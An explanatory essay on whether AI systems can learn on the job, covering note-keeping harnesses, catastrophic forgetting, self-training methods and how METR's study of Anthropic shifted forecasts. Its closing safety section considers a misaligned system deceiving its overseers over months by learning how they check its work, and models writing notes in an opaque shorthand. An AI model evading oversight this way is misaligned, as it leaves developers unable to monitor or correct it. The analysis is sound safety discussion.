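People take on few long projects in a lifetime, probably too few to teach a network like today's how to carry one out. One participant concluded that evolution had already given people a foundation for this. Ancestors who could prepare for winter or raise children over many years left more descendants, so people may be born with some grasp of how to pursue a distant goal. A model doesn't inherit this and has to learn it from text, which contains few good records of anyone working toward a goal for months.

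If evolution gave people the ability to learn from little experience, training on longer tasks should help models acquire it, but they may need a lot of that training to make up for what evolution provided. Once models have the ability, it should be useful in every field, including those where they have never practiced.

This explanation is compatible with the genome's small size, because a drive takes much less information to specify than a skill. Curiosity is the best-studied example. Early game-playing systems failed almost completely at Montezuma's Revenge, in which rewards are rare. Agent57, a DeepMind system, got extra reward for reaching situations it had not seen before. It beat the standard human score in all 57 games of an Atari test, including Montezuma's Revenge, but needed vastly more than two hours of play. Gwern also doubts that children explore especially well, since they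 may watch the same video hundreds of times and often try things in a game more or less at random.

Persistence alone would not give an agent long-horizon fluid intelligence. A stronger drive to make money would not have saved Doubao's vending machine business from bankruptcy unless it had also led the model to work out which products fit the machine.

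## Whether notes or further training can stand in for learning on the job

A company that wants its agent to get better at a job can keep the agent's whole history in the input, have the agent write notes, or continue training its weights. It can do any of these before anyone explains why people learn more than AI systems from less data.

### Keeping everything in the input

In the first method, the harness keeps every file the agent reads and every correction it receives in the prompt word for word, so nobody has to guess in advance what will matter. This worked fairly well in short series of tasks, but a job soon fills the context window. If the agent in the billing software read 300 files of 3,000 tokens each on its first Monday, they would take up 900,000 tokens of a million-token window. At that rate, a window ten times as large would be full in about two weeks.

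### Notes for a project that lasts weeks

Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents*, describe a harness from Salesforce that treats every context window as temporary. Anything the agent needs later has to be in a file. The files form seven levels, from single tool calls that take seconds up to the goal of the whole project, and each level has a file of limited length that summarizes the level below. The most capable model, called the driver, reads no more than 40 lines of any log. It works in short cycles:

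1. A clock starts a fresh driver session.
2. The driver reads its last checkpoint, then the human supervisor's past decisions, the plan, the open questions and the records of current experiments.
3. It applies rules it wrote earlier, such as when to stop a failing experiment, and writes instructions for worker sessions, most of which use cheaper models.
4. It writes a new checkpoint and chooses when to wake up next. The harness does not let the session end without the checkpoint.

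In a ten-day trial, the agent reproduced a published result about reinforcement learning while a person checked in once a day. The driver woke 211 times. Its context was wiped 47 times, and each time it resumed from the files.

Some lessons transferred very well through notes. Three worker sessions had failed to get one training job below 958 seconds per step. The driver then listed six possible causes and sent a worker new instructions every half hour, which brought the time down to 180 seconds. Cheaper sessions could then reuse the recipe from the notes.

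Another lesson needed more than a note. A worker stopped while the job it was watching was still running, which left a machine idle. The agent added a rule against this to every worker's instructions, but it happened again. The problem ended only when the harness began to block workers from stopping before their jobs finished. A program can enforce a lesson this precise, but it could not enforce a vague distrust of the currency conversion code.

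Nijkamp and colleagues call the result "accumulation, not learning" and present the trial as proof that such a system can work. They did not run the same project without the files, so the trial doesn't show how much the notes improved the agent's work.

### The saxophone students

Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, doubts that written lessons can replace practice. A child learns the saxophone by blowing into it, listening and adjusting. Patel imagines instead giving each student only one attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes detailed instructions about what went wrong. The next student reads them and tries to play Charlie Parker. In this scenario, no student ever learns to play, however good the instructions become, and Patel thinks users who keep improving a prompt are like the teacher. According to StationLM, a site that summarizes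 podcasts, Patel still held in August 2026 that no text would let a student "just nail the saxophone from the first try".

The best reply is that these students are beginners, while a model has already had an enormous amount of practice. The model is more like a professional saxophonist sitting in with an unfamiliar band for one night. She couldn't have learned the instrument from notes, but a few pencil marks showing where the singer slows down will help her a great deal. The rounding rule in the billing software is a similar detail that a note can convey. The saxophonist can also correct mistakes during the evening, as a model can during a session.

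One of Patel's own examples supports the reply. When Patel wrote essays with a model, its suggestions for roughly the first four paragraphs were bad. Patel rewrote those paragraphs and showed the model the new versions, and its suggestions became good. The model lost this understanding when the session ended. But it had gained the understanding from a few paragraphs of text, which a harness could save and give to the model again the next day, so nobody would have to describe Patel's style.

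The reply gets weaker as experience builds up. After six months there would be hundreds of rewritten paragraphs, too many to show the model every time. By then a human editor would have a sense of what Patel wants, even in cases that none of the examples covers. A model given the ten closest examples has to work this out again in every session. *When Memories Get Good*, an essay on LessWrong, nevertheless argues that input and memory together can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. It also sketches an untested way to train models for this with reinforcement learning. If developers rewarded a model for notes that improved its later attempts, it might get much better at deciding what to write down.

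### Can a model with fixed weights learn a new field?

Steven Byrnes thinks a model cannot acquire some knowledge from its input. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, he imagines putting several linear algebra textbooks into the input of a model whose training data contained no linear algebra. He predicts that the model could not solve hard problems that go beyond the books.

This is because the ideas build on one another. Eigenvectors make no sense without matrix multiplication, which makes no sense without matrices. A model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have worked out. Since the weights don't change, the model has to work up from matrices to eigenvectors again for every token it writes. A student's brain changes as she spends months on the same books, so the first chapter is easy by the time she reaches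 the fifth.

Byrnes also argues that a model can't acquire this ability by imitating learners. Suppose a program teaches itself the video game Breakout by adjusting its weights over a million steps, and a second network trains to predict its moves. Developers then freeze the second network's weights. Byrnes expects this network to play about as well as the program it imitated, but not to go on discovering better strategies. To do that, it would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes without changing its weights. Similarly, a model could imitate someone before and after a month of studying mathematics, but it couldn't imitate the learning itself well enough to learn a field missing from its training data.

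A commenter replied that a model can write down a simple explanation of a matrix and read it later, which gives even its lowest layers something useful to start from. Byrnes answered that the textbooks already contain such explanations. The commenter thought that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations that suit it better than a textbook's, and to try another when one doesn't help. Another commenter trained a small network of a different type on 50-step records of a program learning which of several options gave the highest reward, and found that the network kept learning up to step 100. The task was very simple, but the result shows that a network can imitate some learning beyond the length of its examples.

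Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment. GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games with fixed weights, so a model can build on at least a few new rules. The games had far fewer layers of new ideas than linear algebra, but most jobs also have far fewer. The rounding rule, for example, is a new fact, but it uses only ideas that every programmer knows. Byrnes's argument is therefore a bigger problem for original research than for billing software. It also doesn't apply to methods that change the weights, and Byrnes expects someone to invent one that works.

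### Catastrophic forgetting

Further training can put a lesson into the weights, but the same weights also hold the model's old skills. A model with only two weights shows what can go wrong. It multiplies its two inputs by the weights and adds the results:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The model's first task is to answer 2 when the input is (1, 1), which it does with both weights at 1. A developer then trains it to answer 3 when the input is (1, 0). Since the second input is zero, w₂ has no effect on the answer, so training raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ at 1. The model now gets the new task right but answers 4 on the old one. It could do both tasks with w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1, but training on the new task alone doesn't change w₂.

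Hou and colleagues group the standard remedies into four families, and all of them can be tried on this model:

- Replay mixes old examples into the new training. The error on (1, 1) then pushes w₂ down to −1.
- Gradient methods restrict the direction of each change so that it leaves the old answers alone. Here, w₂ must fall by as much as w₁ rises, which also leads to 3 and −1.
- Regularization adds a penalty for changing weights that the old task relied on. Elastic weight consolidation uses (λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)², where θᵢ* is the old value of a weight, Fᵢ is its estimated importance, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In this example w₁ stops somewhere between 1 and 3, so both answers are slightly wrong.
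- Architecture methods freeze the old weights and add new ones for the new task. This protects the old skill, but the model keeps growing.

Replay works well in large models if the developer still has the old data. Hou and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained models of up to 10 billion weights on new text mixed with a little of the original text, and temporarily raised the size of the training steps again. The models learned from the new text and performed almost as well on the old text as before.

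Without such protection, further training can do a lot of damage. In one study of models with 1 to 7 billion weights, factual knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension declined, and the larger models forgot more. In another, models became worse at following instructions and lost some of their safety training. Some of the apparent forgetting is reversible, because the model still has the knowledge but no longer responds in the right way. Reinforcement learning tends to cause less forgetting than training on examples from elsewhere, because the model learns from its own attempts and so its behavior changes less.

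### Loss of plasticity

A network can also lose the ability to learn new things, which researchers call loss of plasticity. During training, some units start to output zero for every input. Small changes to their weights no longer affect their output, so training can't make them active again. Other units develop such large weights that an ordinary training step hardly changes what they do.

Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues at the University of Alberta trained a network on thousands of successive tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of picture apart. Its accuracy was 89% on an early task but 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a network with no hidden layers. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps a running score for each unit based on its activity and the strength of its outgoing connections. Every so often, the method gives a few of the lowest-scoring units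 new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero, so the new weights don't disturb the network's current answers. With this change, the network kept learning new tasks well.

These networks were tiny compared with a language model. A model retrained a few times may never run into the problem, but one trained every night for years might.

### Training during use, and models that write their own lessons

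Test-time training changes a model's weights while it works on a problem. For an ARC puzzle, the harness turns the puzzle's few examples into many by rotating and flipping them, trains the model on these, then has it solve the puzzle. The change is normally temporary, so nothing carries over to the next puzzle.

To reduce the computing resources such training needs, developers often freeze the model and train a small add-on. A weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns becomes W + BA, where B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. That leaves about 131,000 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million.

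A model can also learn to prepare its own training material. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, call their version SEAL. The model reads a passage and writes down facts that follow from it. The system trains an add-on on the passage and these statements, takes the passage away and asks questions about it. It does this with five sets of statements for each passage, and then trains the model to write more like the set that led to the best answers. After two rounds with 50 passages each, a model with 7 billion weights answered this share of questions correctly:

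| Training material | One passage | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's own statements, before SEAL training | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and statements by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and the model's own statements, after SEAL training | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone hardly helped, although the model understood these passages well when they were in its input. Even after SEAL training, it got more than half of the questions wrong without the passage in its input. For a single document, letting the model read it still works much better than training on it.

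Each test of a set of statements took 30 to 45 seconds, so 250 tests run one after another would take two to three hours. When Zweiger and colleagues trained the model on a series of passages, it gradually forgot the earlier ones. SEAL also needs questions with known answers. Someone would have to write these about Monday's bug fixes, or the model would have to write them itself and might leave out whatever it had misunderstood.

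A commenter on Byrnes's post pointed to a February 2026 method from Sakana AI that skips the training run. A second network reads a document and produces the add-on directly. Byrnes did not count this as real continual learning, because it stores information without giving the model new ways of thinking.

### Sleep phases and self-editing

Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, a paper from Google Research and Cornell, try to prevent forgetting by moving knowledge to more stable weights before anything overwrites it. The model has a chain of blocks that update at different rates. One block might update every 1,000 steps and the next every 10,000. When the faster block is due for an update, the model stops taking in new data and consolidates its memory:

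1. It calculates the update to the fast block but does not apply it yet.
2. It adds a small set of new weights to the slower block.
3. It compares its old self, the teacher, with a student that has the updated fast block and the new weights. It trains only the new weights, until the student responds as the teacher did.
4. It applies the update and clears any add-ons left in the fast block from earlier sleep phases.

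In a second stage, called dreaming, the model writes its own training texts, much as in SEAL. It also activates randomly chosen parts of the network to mix in unrelated knowledge. The system trains separate copies of the model on these texts and rewards the model for texts that improve a copy.

On the questions that SEAL used, the best version scored 48.9% after one passage and 46.2% after 200, while SEAL scored 46.7% and 43.2%. Without dreaming, it scored 35.7% and 36.2%, about four points more than the untrained model, so most of the improvement on this test came from the self-written texts. On a small set of eight ARC puzzles, with five attempts at each, the method succeeded 32 times (80%) and SEAL 29 times (72.5%).

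The better evidence for consolidation comes from a test in which models learned to translate Manchu and Kalamang, two languages missing from their earlier training. A model that relied on its input did much worse when it had to learn both languages in sequence. A model with three stages of consolidation did almost as well as when it learned each language separately. Models given ordinary further training forgot at least one of the languages. A job requires this kind of retention, but the test covered only two languages, and the network gains weights during consolidation. Most of the models in these experiments had 8 billion weights or fewer.

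*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, November 2026) let a model with 27 billion weights edit those weights directly, using code it wrote and no training. The best of its first eight sessions under the main test procedure raised its accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. In five of the eight, the model withdrew its edit. Part of the gain came from finishing more answers. On one problem, the original model had repeated one sentence 549 times until it ran out of space. The edit seems to have corrected a fault in how the model answered rather than taught it anything new. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another.

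### Retraining on what users do

Developers can already get lessons into the weights, though more slowly, by training the next version on work collected from users. The replay experiments support the view that they can continue from the existing weights and mix in some older data. A reader made this point in objecting to an account in Transformer, a publication about AI, which described updating a model as retraining it on everything it already learned plus the new material.

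The delay that comes with further training is harder to avoid. An employee can often apply a correction the same day. GPT-6.2 came out about 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra, so even if it had learned everything useful from Astra's work, some of those lessons would have been about 11 weeks old before it could apply them.

Some companies want to shorten this delay by training on feedback as it arrives. According to Inc. Russia, the start-up Trajectory lets customers connect an open model to their own software, collect data on how well the model works and retrain it automatically. One customer, Harvey, uses Trajectory to train models to analyze contracts. Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* describes another start-up, Engram, which wants to train a team's knowledge into a model's weights so that the model has as much knowledge of the company as an employee of several years. Neither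 account includes measurements of how much the models improve.

User feedback is a weak signal. If an agent takes 300 steps to fix a bug and the user clicks a thumbs-up, the click doesn't show which steps were good. It may not mean the repair worked, either. Kongsilp's judge made a similar mistake when it took polite thanks for approval. A written correction contains much more information, but a person or a program has to turn it into training examples that teach the right lesson.

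### One lesson for every copy

If further training works, whatever one AI system learns on the job will be able to reach millions of others, because a developer can copy weights or notes exactly. This is why Patel thinks that learning on the job could set off an intelligence explosion. Employees have to teach one another what they learn, and much gets lost along the way. For example, if one agent discovers that a popular payment library loses certain refunds, and 100,000 other agents would each have needed four hours to find this out, sharing the lesson saves 400,000 hours of work.

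That works best for lessons that apply everywhere. Many lessons from a job are local. The rounding rule, for example, would be a mistake at any other company. Some lessons are also confidential. If a developer trained one law firm's negotiating tactics into shared weights, the model might reveal them to the firm's opponents. A separate add-on or notes file for each customer avoids this, but then other customers don't benefit from the lesson. A company can also read and delete notes, whereas finding and removing a single fact from trained weights is very hard.

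Separate weights for each customer also cost more to run, because a server saves money by using the same weights for many conversations at once. StationLM puts the most economical number for DeepSeek V3 at more than 2,400. If every customer had its own complete model and only 24 conversations at a time, loading the weights would cost about 100 times as much per conversation. Small add-ons avoid most of this cost because customers still share the large model.

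Safety testing slows sharing further, because old test results don't cover changed weights. Many alignment methods also assume a single model that doesn't change, according to the talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025). That assumption matters because further training can weaken a model's safety training, and a harmful lesson would spread as easily as a useful one. A developer that updated 10,000 customers' add-ons every night would have 10,000 changed systems to test each morning. It could instead combine the lessons and test one new model a month, but then a lesson from the first day would take about four weeks to reach the other copies.

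## Whether the gap will last and what it means for forecasts

Dwarkesh Patel spent much of 2025 and 2026 arguing that poor learning on the job would limit AI systems. Early in 2026, he would still have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. But in November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) predicted that AI systems would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027.

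Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) repeated that missing learning abilities make models less productive, and complained that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. He still thinks that models learn badly, but he changed his mind about how much this slows AI research.

### The argument for slower progress

Patel's original argument runs roughly as follows:

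1. Much valuable work depends on what a worker learns over weeks or months of doing it.
2. AI systems learn little in this way.
3. Nothing else will make up for this within the next few years.
4. Benchmarks mostly measure the skill that a system brings to a task, so their trends overstate how soon AI systems will take over such work.

According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" in June 2025, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed some months later. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel noted that AI developers were paying a supply chain of companies to build practice environments for skills such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. Patel reasoned that this would be pointless if the developers were close to a system that learned as people do, because such a system could pick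 up Excel on the job.

That inference is weaker than it looks, because a developer that expected to have a good learner in three years might still want a model that can use Excel now, which it could sell in the meantime.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed have a more general reason to think trained skill will never be enough. Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes their "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that everything an agent believes about it is an approximation the agent has to keep correcting. A larger training set would help, but the billing software and its customers will change next month. Sutton estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. He is more optimistic about other methods, calls catastrophic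 forgetting "totally curable", and has founded a company with Javed to build agents that learn continuously.

The essay *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* takes the argument seriously but doesn't endorse it. It gives only about a 20% chance that weak fluid intelligence would seriously slow AI progress relative to the median forecasts of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

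### Objections to the argument

One reader of Patel's 2025 post doubted that learning on the job was the main obstacle. At the time, AI systems couldn't match software engineers who had only three hours, too little time for months of experience to matter much. The systems got confused or used their tools badly. This objection was good in 2025, but it is weaker now that agents complete week-long tasks on METR's tests. With fewer simple failures, missing experience probably explains a larger share of those that remain.

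Another objection is that most work needs less learning than it seems to. A participant in the LessWrong discussion expected that almost everything people do at work, including AI research, would turn out to be routine steps. Watching people work can't show whether this is right, because a model already has much of the skill that a new employee learns in her first months.

AI systems may learn little on the job, but they do learn something. Snorkel AI reports that the best systems on Continual Learning Bench capture 25% of the headroom, and there is no human figure to compare this with.

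Most of the disagreement concerns substitutes. In *the next paradigm*, an essay on Patel's site, the optimists reply that more training could solve the problem, as it solved many supposedly fundamental problems in language processing. They think inefficient learning in training hardly matters, because a developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of uses. A training run that cost $1 billion and served 10 billion sessions would add ten cents to each. That works for teaching a model to use Excel, which millions of customers need, but no developer would spend $1 billion to teach it one company's rounding rule. The model would have to learn that rule efficiently in use, and the optimists expect this ability to improve with training too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also took a more hopeful view of continual learning in August 2025.

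A model might also train itself for each new job. An agent given unfamiliar billing software could build a simulated copy, add thousands of bugs whose fixes a program can check, and practice overnight. It would still learn inefficiently, but its employer might not care. When a LessWrong participant raised this possibility, models could not yet do it reliably. Even if they could, the simulated copy would contain only what the agent already knew or guessed about the software. If the agent didn't know that a large customer expected odd rounding, no simulated customer would complain when it was missing. Sutton and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake" partly because no simulator is as complex as the world.

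### Using trained skill to build better learners

Patel's newer argument avoids these difficulties. Even if AI systems remain poor learners, they could become excellent at AI research, where developers can give them enormous amounts of practice. Their research could then produce systems that learn well.

Patel's main evidence is progress in mathematics, where models went from unreliable addition in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that these systems have shown little sign of asking powerful questions or opening new fields. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research, where developers mainly want a method that works. A laboratory can check many ideas by training a model and measuring how well it predicts unseen text. Patel also lists more direct tests of general ability, such as how quickly a system masters a video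 game it has never played. The resulting methods often work far outside the task that inspired them. For example, researchers invented the transformer to improve machine translation, and it is now the network design behind today's language models.

Nathan Lambert (2026), who writes about training language models, partly agrees with this in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*. Lambert expects models to surpass people within a few years at the engineering needed to run training on large numbers of chips. That will make experiments much easier, but Lambert doubts that it will make the models dramatically different in nature.

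One of Patel's own findings gives this doubt some support. Patel and a student, Jerry Han, compared training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The data improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and generated more synthetic text. Patel takes this as good news for automation, since the work requires no expertise outside machine learning. But better data gives a model more skill without necessarily making it a better learner. Earlier in the year, in *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) doubted that developers had made much progress on sample efficiency in training. If automated researchers do more of what human researchers have been doing, they may mostly produce models with more accumulated skill.

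### Greenblatt's forecasts and the charge of circularity

Ryan Greenblatt, whose post started the LessWrong discussion, agreed that AI systems are weak at learning over long periods but still expected rapid progress. His earlier post *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimated that progress on METR's tests was about 50% faster in 2025 than its historical rate, with no very large jumps. In the LessWrong post, he expected AI systems to fully automate AI research within 5.5 years, with a 25% chance of this happening within 2.5 years. He expected them to surpass people at everything, including fluid intelligence, between three months and four years after full automation. A comment under *q1 2026 timelines update* gives almost the same forecast, with a median of early 2031 for full automation and a 25% chance by mid-2028.

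When another participant asked what these forecasts rested on, Greenblatt gave rough weights:

| Reason | Weight |
|---|---|
| Extrapolating progress in automating today's AI research | 50% |
| Huge numbers of automated researchers would find a way to human-level fluid intelligence | 25% |
| Extrapolating progress in fluid intelligence itself | 25% |

The weights describe how much each reason mattered to him, so they are not probabilities. He said that even if progress in fluid intelligence looked much slower, the time until his 25% point would probably grow by no more than a factor of two or three.

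The other participant thought the reasoning looked circular. If AI systems rely mostly on accumulated skill, why would they do everything better than the best human researchers? And if they don't do everything better, why would the research that people hand over to them include discovering a better way to learn?

Greenblatt answered that a great deal more AI research of the present kind would probably lead to human-level fluid intelligence, and that AI systems could do this research without having much fluid intelligence themselves. By then, he expected them to learn about as well as somewhat weaker human scientists over a few months of AI research.

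This removes the circularity but leaves the empirical question of whether research of the present kind makes models better learners. The record is mixed. Patel's study suggests that most of the gains in pretraining came from data. But ordinary research took models from under 1% to 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in about eight months, and Claude Fable 5 benefited more from its own notes than its predecessor did. Greenblatt's answer looks good for learning over minutes or hours, but there is hardly any record of learning over months to extrapolate from.

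The same critic expected human judgment to limit any acceleration to a factor of about two. A standard formula, Amdahl's law, shows why. If a fraction f of the work goes s times as fast and the rest goes at the old speed, the whole process speeds up by

S = 1 / [(1 − f) + f/s]

If human judgment takes half of the time and AI systems do the other half instantly, research goes twice as fast and no faster.

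### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic gives the best evidence so far on how much AI systems speed up AI research. Infobae reports that METR worked with the company's internal data from August 12 to October 29, 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, improvement was 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI use accounted for about 80% of it.

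If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI alone makes it about 1.7 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, any part of the research that AI has not sped up took at most 1/1.7, or 59%, of the original time. Human judgment or slow experiments therefore can't take up nearly all of that time, but the critic's limit of a twofold speedup is still possible because it is only slightly above 1.7.

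Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when one includes models from other companies. At 1.4, AI's share would be a speedup of about 1.3, at the top of the range Greenblatt expected for 2026. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, but they could be consistent with its estimate. If 45% of the research went 12 times as fast and the rest didn't change, research overall would go 1.7 times as fast.

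Outsiders can't check the figure of 80%. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speedup would show other developers how to go faster. Anthropic also has a stake in the figure because, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, it has promised to take specific security and monitoring measures by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one. METR's finding is close to that threshold.

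For long-run learning, the study supports only part of Patel's route. Models that rely heavily on accumulated skill can evidently speed up research a great deal, but mostly as assistants to people who have spent years learning which experiments are worth running. According to McCandlish's summary, METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. The index also measures well-defined tasks, so it could rise twice as fast even if models improved no more over six months in a job than they did before. METR could test this by giving successive internal models the same series of tasks, with and without their earlier experience.

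Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, asks whether the speedup could reinforce itself. More capable models add to the total research effort, which in turn produces more capable models. Progress keeps accelerating without additional chips only if each round yields a larger improvement than the last. Davidson concluded from METR's study that better models add far more research work than he had thought. He changed his mind much less about whether a shortage of computing power for experiments will eventually limit the effect. Others expect diminishing returns. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes an analysis by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that each unit of AI progress has taken more resources than the one before, and that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

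### The AI Futures Project's new dates

The AI Futures Project, best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts more in response to METR's study than to any other evidence. In April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had become only slightly earlier.

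Five days after METR's study, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. A company with such a system would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Kokotajlo had previously given such a system a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been around 2030. Kokotajlo's forecasting model had put the chance of a speedup as large as 1.7 by November 2026 at less than 4%. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI systems able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

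The forecasters tried several methods:

| Method | Date of the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the speedup per point of a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of research that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
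| Extending self-reported gains in productivity | Mid-2028 |

The dates are close together, but most of the methods draw on the same few sources from inside AI companies, so an error in METR's estimate would shift several of the dates at once.

None of the methods measures how quickly a system improves at an unfamiliar job. "Research taste" comes closest, since it means good judgment about which experiments are worth doing, and people acquire it over years. The forecast extrapolates taste along with general progress, which assumes that developers can train it into a model beforehand. They may be able to, because a large company has records of many thousands of experiments and their results. But if good taste depends on what one laboratory found last month, an AI researcher that can't keep learning will fall behind. The forecast for white-collar work goes further because it covers jobs that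 people learn over months. A 35% to 65% chance before 2028 therefore implies a similar chance that, within about a year, AI systems will either learn such jobs or no longer need to.

Other forecasters are more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. In a discussion that Patel (2026) introduces in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI systems will surpass every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Naam goes further and argues that data from actual work at OpenAI and Google contradict the benchmark trends behind the early dates.

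### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In late November, OpenAI published a record of how well its successive base models predict unseen text. *AI #196*, an issue of Mowshowitz's newsletter, notes that OpenAI asked other developers to do the same and proposed using such figures to help pace AI development. These results can be expressed as the loss L, the prediction error from pretraining, or as perplexity, e^L. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

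Developers can lower a model's loss by adding text, using better methods or better data, or making the model larger, so a falling loss alone doesn't show which of these caused it. Adding text is an inefficient way to lower the loss, because in the Chinchilla formula, halving the part that depends on data takes about 12 times as much data.

If OpenAI had trained two models on the same text and the newer one had a lower loss, the newer one would have learned more from the same experience. But if the newer model trained on more or better text, it may simply know more about the subjects in the test. Patel's comparison of data with network designs makes this a plausible explanation for at least part of the improvement.

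OpenAI could separate knowledge from learning by measuring loss separately at different positions in the input. Suppose an old and a new model each read a large, unfamiliar code project from the beginning, and the new model predicts it better. If its lead is the same at line 10 and line 10,000, it probably just started with more skill. If its lead grows as it reads, it is learning more from the project than the old model. This test would only measure learning within one context window, so even a large improvement would not show whether the model could build on the project's lessons three months later.

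### If the gap closes in one year or in ten

A simple scenario shows how much a forecast depends on long-run learning. Suppose that people in an office job spend 40% of their hours on work that any skilled newcomer could do, and 60% on work that takes months of experience in that office. At the end of 2026, AI systems can do half of the work a newcomer could do, and ordinary training raises this share to 75% by the end of 2027 and 100% by the end of 2028. Using notes, they can also do 10% of the work that takes experience. That share stays at 10% until AI systems learn over months as well as people do, and then rises steadily to 100% over two years.

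The table shows the share of all hours that AI systems could take over:

| End of year | Gap closes at the end of 2027 | Gap closes at the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 26% | 26% |
| 2027 | 36% | 36% |
| 2028 | 73% | 46% |
| 2029 | 100% | 46% |
| 2036 | 100% | 46% |
| 2038 | 100% | 100% |

A benchmark made up of newcomers' tasks would reach 100% at the end of 2028 in both cases. Someone who used that date as a forecast for the whole job would be one year too early in the first case and ten years too early in the second. A forecaster who thought the two cases equally likely would expect 73% at the end of 2029, the average of 100% and 46%, but neither case produces that result. Giving an employer both numbers would be more useful than giving the average.

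The date on which the gap closes also depends on the speed of research. Suppose that closing it takes ten years of research at the pace of 2024 and 2025:

| Pace of research | Time until the gap closes |
|---|---|
| Same as in 2024 and 2025 | 10 years |
| Steadily 1.4 times as fast | 7.1 years |
| Steadily twice as fast | 5 years |
| Twice as fast now, then doubling every year | 2.2 years |
| As above, but half of the research can't go faster than it used to | At least 5 years |

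The last two rows cover the dispute between Greenblatt and his critic. If inventing a better learner mostly requires trying many promising ideas, automated researchers could do in two years what would otherwise take ten. But if half the work requires judgment that comes only from years of research experience, the gap will last into the 2030s no matter how good AI systems become at everything else.

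### Consequences for safety

Many AI safety researchers worry about a misaligned system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* argues that weak fluid intelligence is very good news for safety while it lasts, since a system may need strong general reasoning to deceive its developers successfully. Weak long-run learning would be a further handicap. To fool its overseers for months, a system would have to find out how they check its work, notice which of its tricks failed and adjust. If it starts every session fresh, it can carry those lessons forward only in notes, which the overseers can read. (They may find this harder if models write notes in a shorthand of their own, as GPT-6 Astra did in ARC-AGI-3.)

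This protection is limited because a system can misuse the skills it already has without learning anything new. Breaking into a computer network can take hours rather than months, and developers already train models heavily on programming and cybersecurity.

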